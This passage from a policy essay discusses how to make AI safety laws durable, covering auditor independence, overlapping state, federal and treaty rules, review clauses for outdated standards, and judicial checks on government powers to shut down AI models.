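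Licensed auditors can produce evidence independent of both the company and the government of the day. They also become an interest group with a reason to defend the rule, as Patashnik recommends in his research. Auditors would still write their reports if a president stopped reading them, and if the law required a public summary, investors and courts could still use the findings.

Auditors may try to please the companies that pay them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. An AI law could ban auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit and make developers change auditors every few years. A public body could also choose the auditor and pay it from a common fund, so that an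 auditor would not lose the client by being strict. None of this helps if the licensing office approves everyone who applies, so letting states run their own licensing as well would be useful.

### Overlapping laws and treaties

The calculation for three jurisdictions shows why several layers of law are attractive, but real governments are probably far from independent of one another. On one night in November 2026 Democrats took six governorships from Republicans, and Lau and colleagues report that the party also gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. These gains may help enforcement in the next few years, but they show that a national swing can change many states at once. New York deliberately copied California's law, so the two probably share any flaws. The EU's politics are more separate, although it also faces American pressure.

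Under federal preemption, a single act of Congress can remove every state rule on a subject. Cato prefers broad preemption but would accept a narrower version covering activities that most obviously cross state lines, such as AI development. A more durable version would suspend state laws only while the federal duties are in force and funded. If a later Congress repealed those duties, the state laws would return automatically. This would shorten any lapse in the rules from years to days, though companies would have to keep track of suspended state laws.

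Overlapping rules make companies satisfy several authorities, so companies may spend more on paperwork than on safety. Overlap also adds little if all the rules share the same weakness, such as requiring companies to publish plans without giving any authority the power to stop a release.

A treaty could ease the fear that a rival will ignore safety rules, which is the main reason governments give for dropping them. Each country would have some assurance that others were bound, and leaving would harm its relations with the other members. But strong treaties are hard to get, and in the United States a president can often leave one without a vote in Congress. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. It had joined without the Senate's consent, which made rejoining easy as well. Treaties last longer when members also write the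 duties into their own law and can check one another's compliance.

### The risk of locking in mistakes

The main objection to durable rules is that legislators will get some of them wrong, and AI changes so quickly that a good rule may become a bad one within a few years. A training compute threshold could miss dangerous models that need less compute, or burden harmless ones once compute is cheap. A law that requires one testing method might keep companies from using a better one.

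A rule that lasts can become outdated. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the ban came to cover pesticide residues whose risk was negligible. Congress did not exempt pesticides until 1996. An outdated AI rule could do more harm if it diverted safety staff from a serious new danger to an old one.

One option is to require a review at fixed intervals but keep the rule in force unless legislators change it. This provides much of the benefit of a sunset clause without the risk that the rule will lapse because Congress is busy. The review should cover every part of the rule that might fail, including the definition of an incident, which California's review leaves out.

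Legislators can also fix the duty in statute and let experts adjust the technical standards. The Clean Air Act has long required the Environmental Protection Agency to limit common air pollutants enough to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and to review those limits every five years. An AI statute could similarly forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and let regulators decide which tests show that risk.

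The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a good precedent from international law. Its members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals it already covers without asking every parliament to ratify the change, though adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment. Members can therefore respond to new science without renegotiating the whole agreement.

Anyone who can update a standard can also weaken it. A hostile official could leave the duty untouched and approve a test that every model passes. Legislators can make this harder by keeping the old standard in force until a new one is ready, and by requiring public reasons that a court can review. They could also let regulators tighten a standard quickly but require a vote before loosening it. The FRONTIER Act does the opposite for compute thresholds, since its Under Secretary could raise them, which loosens the rule,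 but not lower them.

A rule that is easier to tighten than to loosen will sometimes be too strict, and people will lose useful products as a result. That loss is acceptable for duties that concern mass deaths, where the harm from a lenient rule may be impossible to correct, but not for ordinary consumer rules, which legislators can repair after something goes wrong. Durability is therefore easiest to justify in a short statute about the worst harms.

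### Shutdown powers in the wrong hands

A lasting power to stop AI systems would pass to every later government, including one that wanted to punish a company or shut down a chatbot whose answers it disliked. Cato argues that the White House's treatment of Anthropic shows how officials may use wide discretion, and that Congress should not give them more. The concern is greater for AI than for most products because people use these systems to write, to do research and to run political campaigns.

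Cato proposes that officials should have to persuade a judge before they can shut down a model. It says the law should name one responsible agency, set a clear threshold for action and make the government prove its case, rather than make the developer prove its model harmless. As an example of a clear threshold, Cato cites a draft law from Anthropic that uses more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

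These are good protections, but the threshold is hard to apply before a disaster, when a judge would have to predict whether a model might contribute to enough deaths to meet it. The statute could make the decision easier by listing the kinds of test results that count as evidence. The government also cannot reasonably carry the burden of proof if only the developer holds the evidence, so this protection needs to come with a right to test the model.

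Requiring a judge's approval in advance could be too slow when an AI agent is already attacking hospitals. American surveillance law has a workable compromise for emergencies: the Attorney General can authorise surveillance at once but must apply to a court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let officials stop a system immediately but require them to justify the order within a week. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would last up to 45 days, and companies could go to court only against the final order that follows. A shorter limit would reduce safety only slightly, because officials with good evidence should be able to persuade a judge in a week.

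Limits on the power might also help it survive. If an administration used an unchecked power against its enemies, the other party would have a strong reason to abolish it.

Requiring a judge's approval protects a company from an official who is too eager to act, but it doesn't help when an official refuses to act against a friend's dangerous model. Congress could cover that case by letting a licensed assessor or a state attorney general bring the same evidence to the same judge.
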